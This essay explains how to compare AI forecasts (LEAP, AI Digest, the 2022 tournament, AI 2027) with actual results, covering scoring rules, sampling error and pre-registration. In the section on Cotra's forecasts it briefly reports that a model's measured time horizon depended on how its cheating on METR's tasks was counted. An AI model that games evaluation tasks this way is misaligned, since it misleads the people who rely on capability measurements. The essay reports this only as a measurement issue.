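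titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose two experts are asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid", and both answer 30%. The first is certain that progress won't be rapid but thinks 30% of the panel will misjudge it. The second thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress, in which case everyone will choose "rapid", and a 70% chance that nobody will.

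The second expert's best answer depends on how the researchers score it. LEAP squares the error, so the best answer is 30%, the average of the possible results. Without squaring, the best answer would be 0%, the more likely of the two results. Few people would work this out in the middle of a survey, especially as the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster later admitted that he had misread the question.

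The institute corrected the paper, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists, and changed its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended the design by arguing that the panel's votes in 2030 will settle the question, whereas people may still disagree then about how fast progress has been. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but the answers still aren't probabilities. titotal suggests asking experts for both a probability and a forecast of the votes, so that the first records what they believe and the second can be scored. The institute also pointed out that its main findings are based on many other questions, and titotal agreed. Copies of the first version are still online with the old wording, so anyone citing the paper should say which version they used.

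A commenter on titotal's post noted that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher. Metaculus's median date for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, after the scenario's deadline. Panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes still had to choose it as the closest match, so a high figure for "slow" could include people who expected quite a lot of progress and people who expected almost none.

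### What a headline figure leaves out

A median doesn't show how far apart the answers are. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter below 30%. If AI solves such a problem next year, the experts who put the chance above 81% will hardly be surprised.

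The experts' median forecast for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 was 18%. A quarter of experts forecast 9% or less, and a quarter forecast 30% or more. The typical expert also saw a 25% chance that the figure would exceed 28%, so a result of 30% would be well above the median but not very surprising. Across LEAP's questions, about half of the total spread comes from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

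Summaries can also get the median itself wrong. In its list of highlights, Stanford HAI gives the experts' forecast for work hours as 80%, but the same chapter later gives 18%, which matches LEAP's paper. If the figure in 2030 is 40%, it will be 22 points above the experts' forecast, but a reader who trusted the highlight would report that it was 40 points below.

Sometimes a summary is accurate but leaves out what the respondents meant. In an earlier LEAP wave, superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would beat their own results on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, in 2028. The median was 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, and the institute's blog post called the superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of them expected an early win because of how the test works, for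 example because it includes many questions on weather, sports and finance, where AI benefits from access to data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this reading, but the written explanations it quotes are in the institute's own report.

People can easily drop the condition when they cite the answer to a conditional question. Such a question asks what will happen if something else happens first, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins the election. LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) has this form. The researchers defined AGI as a system that outperforms a top professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happened, expected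 it by 2050.

"Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition attached to the forecast. With an 80% chance that the condition holds and a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if it does, the overall chance is only about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so they think AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. This date is approximate, because the two medians need not come from the same person.

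*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the tenth wave, could lead readers to the same mistake. It says rapid AI progress could bring a ten-year jump in life expectancy. An observer who finds no such jump in 2040 can't say the forecast failed if AI progress was slow.

### Fixing a prior expectation

An observer who wants to use a forecast as a prior expectation should save it in a form that nobody can change later. The table shows such a record for the public's forecast of eight-hour tasks.

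| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The group and how it was recruited | LEAP's public panel: engaged survey-takers, weighted to match US adults |
| The exact question | The full text from the wave's report, not the blog summary |
| The rule that settles it | An 80% time horizon of at least eight hours on METR's benchmark, with the version of the tasks |
| When people answered | 20 April to 11 May 2026 |
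| What they could have known | A horizon of 1.5 hours at the start, and METR's new result on 8 May |
| The whole distribution | The median of 2037, the quartiles and the number of respondents |
| A stable copy | A dated copy in a public web archive |

Benchmarks change, so the version of the test matters. In 2025, LEAP's experts forecast a best score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. Epoch AI has since corrected the benchmark, which raised models' scores. The observer has to decide which version counts before looking up the latest score, or they may choose the one that makes the better story.

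The same goes for choosing the question. If a panel answered 20 questions and the results exceeded the median forecast on ten of them, an observer who chooses afterwards can present those ten as surprises and leave out the rest. It is safer to record every capability question from one wave and then report all the results. An observer who already knows some of the results can ask a colleague who doesn't to choose the questions, or at least disclose that they knew.

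Often no one recorded what people expected. An observer may believe that nobody expected AI to write a working app from one paragraph, but if no panel was ever asked, the observer can't show what the public expected. The observer can still claim that the ability is new, if older models fail at the same task, or that progress was faster than an earlier trend or than a named person predicted in print.

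Asking people now what they expected two years ago doesn't make up for a missing record, because hindsight bias can distort their memories. Asking an AI system what people would have forecast doesn't either. Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but a good forecast made today doesn't show what anyone believed in 2024, and the system's training data may include the outcome.

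The observer can still record expectations for the next result. Suppose the best model completes 5 of 12 budget apps today. The observer could ask 200 people how many of the 12 the best model will complete next December, with the same prompt and rules, and archive their answers with the date. If the 200 come from a forum for AI enthusiasts, the record will show only what AI enthusiasts expected.

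## Comparing forecasts with what happened

Once the result is known, an observer can subtract the archived forecast from it. Whether the difference is surprising depends on how sure the forecaster was. A single difference is weak evidence of how good the forecaster is.

### How to score a forecast

Suppose one of the 200 people asked about the budget apps gives a median of 8 and an 80% interval from 6 to 10. She sees a 10% chance of fewer than 6 apps and a 10% chance of more than 10. If the best model completes 10, the result is above her median but inside her interval, so it shouldn't surprise her much, whereas a result of 12 should. Someone with the same median but an interval from 7 to 9 should be surprised by either result.

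One result outside an 80% interval doesn't discredit a forecaster, because it should happen one time in five. A forecaster is well calibrated if, over many questions, about 80% of the results fall inside such intervals and events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

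The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

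Statisticians call this rule "proper" because forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models during 2025. Epoch AI reports the median forecasts and the outcomes.

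| Would the rating rise? | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear threats, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although the forecasters were on the right side of 50% on two of the three questions. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

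Some questions are easier than others, so Brier scores are comparable only when forecasters answer the same ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compares superforecasters, who scored 0.081, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101. Neither score can be compared with the 0.26 above.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which now runs LEAP, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The tournament ended on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

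By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes of four AI questions.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
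| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Good forecasters are also sometimes wrong, but their errors should go in both directions. Here AI did better than both groups expected on all four questions.

Over all 38 questions, though, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have done badly.

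Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the earlier trend. An observer who writes that AI "beat the forecasts" should therefore also check whether it beat that trend. If it didn't, the forecasts were too low, but progress was no faster than the earlier trend.

The forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. This counts against the idea that experienced forecasters simply assume little will change.

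### Four surprises or one?

It is tempting to multiply the four probabilities. Suppose a single forecaster had given the superforecasters' figures. If the results were independent, like rolls of four dice, the chance of all four would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003,

which is about 0.003%, or 1 in 32,000. A forecaster who had been that wrong would have no credibility left.

But the results aren't independent, because one advance in language models can make all four more likely. At the other extreme, the Olympiad gold, the least likely result, never happens without the other three. The chance of all four is then the chance of the gold, 2.3%, or 1 in 43. If success on one test makes success on the others more likely, the true figure lies somewhere between 0.003% and 2.3%. To narrow that range, we would also need the forecaster's estimate of, for example, how likely the gold would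 be if models did well on MATH. The experts' figures give a range of 0.2% to 8.6%.

The tournament is good evidence that forecasters underestimated how fast language models would improve between 2022 and 2025, but it shouldn't count as four separate pieces of evidence.

Between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests in which people forecast benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that results on tests such as MATH fell in "the far right tail" of forecasters' distributions. MATH was also in the 2022 tournament, so the two records are not fully independent evidence that forecasters were surprised.

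Later summaries of Steinhardt's contests disagree about who did worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that the superforecasters did, and that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The two summaries may cover different years or different experts, so Steinhardt's own reports are a better source to cite for a ranking.

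### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest's survey, described in *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), gives a less one-sided record. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, who came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the forecasts reflect the expectations of people who already took fast progress seriously.

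| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
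| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. That is fair, though OSWorld is now a weaker example of an accurate benchmark forecast. The best known score was 66.3% when Epoch called the forecast "fairly close", but a correction then raised it to 72.6%, almost 13 points above the median forecast.

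The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because it came within a point of the result only through two groups' opposite errors offsetting each other. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it.

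Forecasters reasonably argued that developers were training hard for SWE-bench Verified and that scores tend to climb quickly once they start to rise. But their median forecast of 88% is above 83.6%, the approximate ceiling implied by the faulty tasks that OpenAI later found. They may have overestimated the highest score the benchmark allowed rather than the models' ability.

The Cybench forecasts were wrong in the other direction. Based on a few dozen written explanations, Epoch guesses that some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend and that others expected companies to keep quiet about models that were good at hacking. The second group was forecasting what companies would publish rather than what their models could do.

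The survey gave respondents an outdated revenue baseline. Its $4.7 billion total used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's baseline. If respondents had applied the same multiple to $6.4 billion, they would have forecast about $22 billion, closing roughly 40% of the gap between the median forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the gap arose because they underestimated growth, as revenue grew by a factor of 4.8 during the forecast year.

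Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. Of the 906 usable intervals, about 77% contained the result, close to the intended 80%. The share for each question ranged from 87% for SWE-bench Verified to 58% for revenue. These are not 906 independent tests of calibration, because there were only seven results. Another result as surprising as the revenue figure would have fallen outside dozens of people's intervals.

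### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that just before LEAP's spring 2026 survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours for the end of the year. The experts' median was only 18 minutes higher than METR's result and the superforecasters' 24 minutes higher, with more than seven months of the year left.

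Here, too, the baseline was out of date. The survey gave the longest horizon as 1.5 hours. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, two weeks before the survey opened, but METR hadn't yet published its measurement. If the horizon starts at 1.5 hours on 20 April and doubles every seven months, as METR originally estimated, it reaches about 3.4 hours at the end of December, almost the same as the experts' forecast. If it starts at 3.1 hours, it reaches about 7 hours. Nobody knows whether the panelists reasoned this way, but a panel with a sensible view of the rate could have forecast half the right value because of the outdated baseline.

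The question stays open until the end of December 2026. METR has warned that its tasks are too short for the newest models, so it may have trouble settling the question precisely.

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares several other LEAP forecasts with results. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026, and the two had passed $100 billion by July. Todd also joined the panel and forecast $225 billion for the leading companies. Anthropic's third-quarter run rate and OpenAI's latest reported run rate add up to about $118 billion, so his forecast is probably too high, as he admits. Of his five forecasts, he counts three as inside his intervals and two as much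 too low.

One of those two was FrontierMath. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and by September the best score was 94%. That score also passed the 75% that LEAP's experts had expected by 2030, but Epoch AI corrected the benchmark after they made that forecast. About a third of the original problems were faulty, so a system that solved everything correctly might have scored only about two-thirds on the old version, which would have put 75% out of reach. Progress was clearly much faster than the panel expected, but the score passed their forecast four years early partly because the test changed.

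### Five problems out of fifteen

LEAP's forecast for another benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), shows how little data there can be behind a beaten forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert, asked between 20 November and 20 December 2025, expected a best score on these difficult competitive programming problems of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, apparently making five years of expected progress in a few weeks.

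The set had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved 5. To estimate what share it would solve of an endless supply of similar problems, one can use the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed share, 5/15, n is 15, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 15% to 58%, which barely excludes 14%. The more cautious exact method, used earlier for the budget app, gives 12% to 62%, which includes 14%. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 right about 5% of the time.

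The best score is also the highest among many models, so luck can inflate it. Suppose five models that can each solve 14% of such problems take the test, and their luck is independent. The chance that at least one solves five or more is about 22%. An observer who looks only at the top score will then mistake one model's luck for improvement.

The forecast was still too low. LEAP asked for the best score, luck included, and the institute confirms that the question will settle at 33% or more. A good forecaster would have allowed for many models, for problem sets that change over time and for the large effect of a single lucky answer. The interval matters for the claim that AI's underlying ability on such problems was already well above 14% in December 2025, because five solved problems are weak evidence for that.

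OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, while the survey was still open, so people who answered in the last nine days could have known about the model, though not its score. The cleanest comparison would use only answers given before the release.

A reader commented under the institute's post that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three between them, so GPT-5.2 raised the total only from three to five. This understates the change, because four models get four tries at each problem. The like-for-like comparison is one problem out of 15 against five out of 15, and a gap at least that large in the newer model's favour would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

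Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025. If that was also on 15 problems, eight were solved and the Wilson interval runs from 30% to 75%, well above 14%. The two scores probably come from different problem sets or settings, so a citation should name the set.

### A forecaster who scores herself

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and writes Planned Obsolescence, took part in AI Digest's survey a week before OpenAI announced o3. Her forecasts were somewhat too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and too low on revenue, which she put at $17 billion when it reached about $30.5 billion. She describes this as the opposite of the conventional wisdom, which is that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be. She still finished third, but a ranking compares forecasters with one another, and most of the others had missed the revenue figure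 too.

In January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. A few weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Planned Obsolescence (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. She now guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours, if it could be measured at all.

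She may well be right, but METR's data don't settle it. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the original forecast of 24 hours has not been met, but otherwise it has been far exceeded. Forecasts need a rule for resolving cases like this, which hers, like most people's, lacked.

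Cotra also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence gives their status on 13 August.

| Field | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
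| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Disputed |

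If her probabilities were right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be achieved by the end of the year. With four and a half months left, two or three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones had been achieved, which is about what a well-calibrated forecaster would see.

Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The two readings are compatible, but the speed estimate rests on her impression of ten tasks. Also, an event with an 80% chance of happening by December will usually happen before December. She noted that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. The scoring relied partly on two AI models, whose results differed for the birthday party task.

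### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and rapidly becomes far more capable than people. The scenario gives many figures for specific dates, so its authors can compare the pace of real events with the scenario's. A pace of 100% means that events happen on schedule, and 50% means that they take twice as long.

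AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, a valuation OpenAI reached in October. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

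The 65% depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concern computing power, and averaging all 15 equally gives 75%. The authors prefer to average within each category first, which gives 65%. For the coding time horizon, actual progress was 104% of the pace in a central version of the authors' model but only 66% of the pace in their published chart, because the chart contained an error. The category for how much AI speeds up research scored poorly mainly because the authors have since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

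In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the pace of real progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. They were most wrong about how much the public would care about AI. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects under state control in mid-2026, which as far as they know hasn't happened.

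The comparison changed again in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. On those numbers, AI is speeding up its own development by more than *AI 2027* predicted for this date, and reality is five months ahead of the scenario. This speedup is the quantity that matters most to the scenario, but the finding depends on METR's estimate, which could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI 2027* has therefore predicted faster progress than occurred on most of the things that people can measure well, but it may have underestimated this speedup, which they measure badly.

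A scenario's events are harder to grade than numerical forecasts. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecaster who helped with the scenario's timelines, finds "scarily close" parallels between the scenario and real events. In the scenario, the Pentagon quietly contracts with the leading AI company, and Anthropic did sign a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. But in February 2026 the defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision that a judge later blocked. Readers could count this as a hit because the government became deeply involved, or as a miss because the two fell out. FutureSearch concedes that it can't measure how many such details were right.

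During 2025, the *AI 2027* team pushed back its median dates for AI that can replace a company's best programmers. In April 2026, two of its members moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. A citation of these forecasts therefore needs to include the date they were made, just as a citation of a benchmark score does.

### Do people generally underestimate AI?

Todd argues that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months, superforecasters and the public most of all, and that only the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. The record offers considerable support for this. Forecasters' estimates were too low in 2022, LEAP's panel underestimated progress in late 2025, and even AI Digest's enthusiasts gave revenue forecasts that were far too low.

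The choice of questions can produce the opposite verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, grades the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true, that AI would win Olympiad gold. The other four gave dates that were too early, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Extreme predictions attract more attention, so a list of the loudest will contain many exaggerations. Benchmarks are biased too, because developers work hard to raise closely watched scores, and they raise those faster than they change offices or public opinion.

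Counting forecasts that are still open also makes underestimates of AI progress look more common than they are. A best score can only rise, so AI can beat a forecast for 2030 at any time, but nobody can call the forecast too optimistic until 2030 is over. Suppose a panel forecasts when AI will reach 20 milestones, and half of its dates will turn out too late and half too early. After a year, three milestones may have arrived well before their forecast dates, while none of the dates that are too early has passed. The count would then show three underestimates and no overestimates, even though the panel has no bias.

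This affects some of Todd's best examples, such as the FrontierMath forecast for 2030. It also affects a December 2024 survey he cites, in which the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. OpenAI claims to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, but nobody has validated the proof, so a strict scorer would have to leave the question open.

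The fairest test is a fixed list of questions that all end on the same day. The 2025 survey comes closest to this, and its forecasts were too high on some questions and too low on others. The settled questions in the 2022 tournament had also reached their end dates. The misses on AI there were all in the same direction, but they largely share a single cause. Together, the two sets of results support a narrower claim than Todd's: people with good forecasting records in other fields have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, while people who follow AI closely were about right on benchmarks in 2025 and much too low on revenue.

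Knowing that past forecasts were biased isn't enough to work out how much to adjust the next one. For example, the people who raised their FrontierMath forecasts after o3 raised them slightly too much. A good short-term record also doesn't show whose long-term view is right. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later.

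The next full set of results will come at the end of 2026, when forecasts from a new AI Digest survey can be checked, along with Cotra's and LEAP's forecast for the time horizon. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the survey, which covered benchmarks, revenue, productivity and public opinion and closed on 25 January 2026.

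## Combining the evidence and publishing it

An observer may now have a benchmark score that beat a forecast, a new proof and a chart of rising revenue. All three suggest that AI is progressing, but some are much stronger evidence than others, and some may overlap. The observer has to work out how much they show together before publishing a claim.

### How much one piece of evidence counts

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if AI progress had beaten expectations, divided by the chance of seeing it if progress had not.

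Suppose a model scores higher than a panel had forecast. The observer might put the chance of such a score at 90% if progress in the field had beaten expectations, and at 30% if it hadn't, since leaked answers or a lucky run could also produce a high score. The likelihood ratio is then 3 to 1. Rising revenue is weaker evidence, because revenue could easily rise either way. If the chances are 60% and 50%, the ratio is only 1.2 to 1. Evidence against the claim that progress beat expectations has a ratio below 1.

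The ratio multiplies the odds that a reader gave the claim beforehand:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A reader who starts at odds of 1 to 1, or 50%, moves to 3 to 1, or 75%. A sceptic who starts at 1 to 4, or 20%, moves to 3 to 4, or about 43%. They can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about how likely the claim is.

The ratio also depends on how the observer found the evidence. Suppose 20 benchmarks have forecasts, and models have a 30% chance of beating each forecast even if progress is only as fast as expected. If the results are independent, the chance that models beat at least one forecast is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. An observer who searches all 20 will almost certainly find a beaten forecast whether or not progress was surprising, so finding one has a ratio of about 1. The ratio of 3 applies only if the observer chose the benchmark before seeing the score.

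### Four pieces of evidence or one?

When pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply. Four pieces at 3 to 1 each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1. The reader who started at even odds ends up about 99% sure, and the sceptic about 95%.

Now suppose the four items are a developer's announcement of a new model and three news stories about it. The announcement has a ratio of 3 to 1. Newspapers will probably cover it whether or not the claim is true. A journalist may occasionally find a fault and drop the story, so suppose each story has a 63% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it isn't. Each story then has a ratio of only 1.05 to 1, and all four items together give 3 × 1.05³, or about 3.5 to 1.

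To find shared sources, the observer can write down for each item of evidence the model, the tasks it did, who ran the test and who first recorded the result. News stories often cite other news stories, so the observer has to follow the links back to someone who had the data. The observer can also check whether a single mistake could make two items wrong.

An observer might have four items about GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI's launch post, a newspaper article about the post, ARC Prize's score on its puzzle games and Epoch AI's results on unsolved Erdős problems. The article adds almost nothing to the post. ARC Prize and Epoch ran their own tests on different tasks, so a mistake in the post wouldn't affect their results. The observer therefore has three fairly separate sources for a claim about Astra. A claim about AI in general would also need results from other developers' models, because all four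 items depend on one model.

The ratios are the observer's own judgements, and multiplying them also multiplies their errors. If the right ratio for each of four independent items is 1.5 rather than 3, the combined ratio is about 5 to 1 instead of 81 to 1. The calculation is useful for finding which items matter most, but nobody should publish "81 to 1" as a measurement.

### A complete evidence file

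The file below supports a claim about hard mathematics. It compares a forecast by LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, with results on Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark.

| Part of the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | By September 2026, the best AI model could solve a larger share of FrontierMath's problems than LEAP's experts had expected for 2030 |
| Prior expectation | A best score of 75% by 2030, recorded in 2025 for the original version |
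| Measured result | 94% in September 2026, on the version that Epoch corrected in June |
| Second measure | GPT-6 Astra proved 2 of 68 unsolved Erdős conjectures, with one attempt at each |
| Strongest contrary evidence | The forecast and the result are for different versions, and 75% may have been out of reach on the original |
| What would overturn it | The best models of September 2026 solve less than 75% of a new set of equally hard problems |
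| Disclosure | The observer chose FrontierMath after seeing the result |

Because so many of the original problems were faulty, the claim is about the share of problems a model can solve, not its score on the original version. The experts presumably thought nearly all the answer keys were right, since Epoch's early checks had found errors in only about 1 in 20 problems. If they allowed for that many errors, a score of 75% meant solving about 79% of the sound problems. The 94% result is well above both figures.

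OpenAI can see the solutions to most of FrontierMath, which might inflate its models' scores. The observer can check this by looking at the scores of a developer without that access. OpenAI's launch post listed three scores at different times for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. All three are above 75%, and only the lowest, 78%, is below 79%. These figures come from a competitor, so the observer should replace them with a score from Epoch if there is one.

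The Erdős result can't show that progress was surprising, because the file contains no forecast for it. But it makes leaked answers a less likely explanation for the FrontierMath scores. A model can't memorise a proof that nobody has written, and both of Astra's proofs passed checking in Lean, a proof-checking language. A leaked answer key couldn't have produced both results, though they aren't fully independent because Epoch ran both benchmarks.

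The observer could word the claim in three ways.

| Strength | Wording |
|---|---|
| Cautious | "The best AI model scored 94% on the corrected FrontierMath in September 2026. In 2025, LEAP's experts had forecast 75% by 2030 on the original version." |
| Moderate | "By September 2026, the best AI model could solve a larger share of FrontierMath's problems than LEAP's experts had expected for 2030." |
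| Strong | "AI is getting better at mathematics faster than people expected." |

The file supports the moderate wording but not the strong one, because some people did expect this pace. Respondents to AI Digest's survey, for example, forecast the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 almost exactly. "Mathematics" also covers much more than problems with a known answer, and Astra solved only a few of the Erdős problems.

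### Registering the question in advance

The observer who wrote this file knew the score before choosing the benchmark. Pre-registration avoids this problem because it requires observers to publicly post a dated copy of the question, the tests and the planned analysis before seeing any results.

An observer can register a test of an AI model before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a study that did this. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the data, the configurations and the rules for excluding answers, and then they tested six models released after that date. The first, Grok 4.20, was the main test, and the other five showed whether the result would last. The researchers had fixed the settings before Grok 4.20 came out, so they couldn't have chosen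 ones that happened to suit it.

The registered file should leave as little as possible to decide later. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers registered their predictions, the pass marks, the exact prompts and the scripts that judged the answers. Their program also checked the model's version after every request and stopped if the version had changed. If they found a flaw in a prediction or pass mark after running the experiments, they left the registered file unchanged so readers could still see the original plan.

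An observer should also disclose what happened before registration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who tries 15 versions of a prompt and registers the last one. That isn't misconduct, but the researcher may have picked that version because it gave the expected result.

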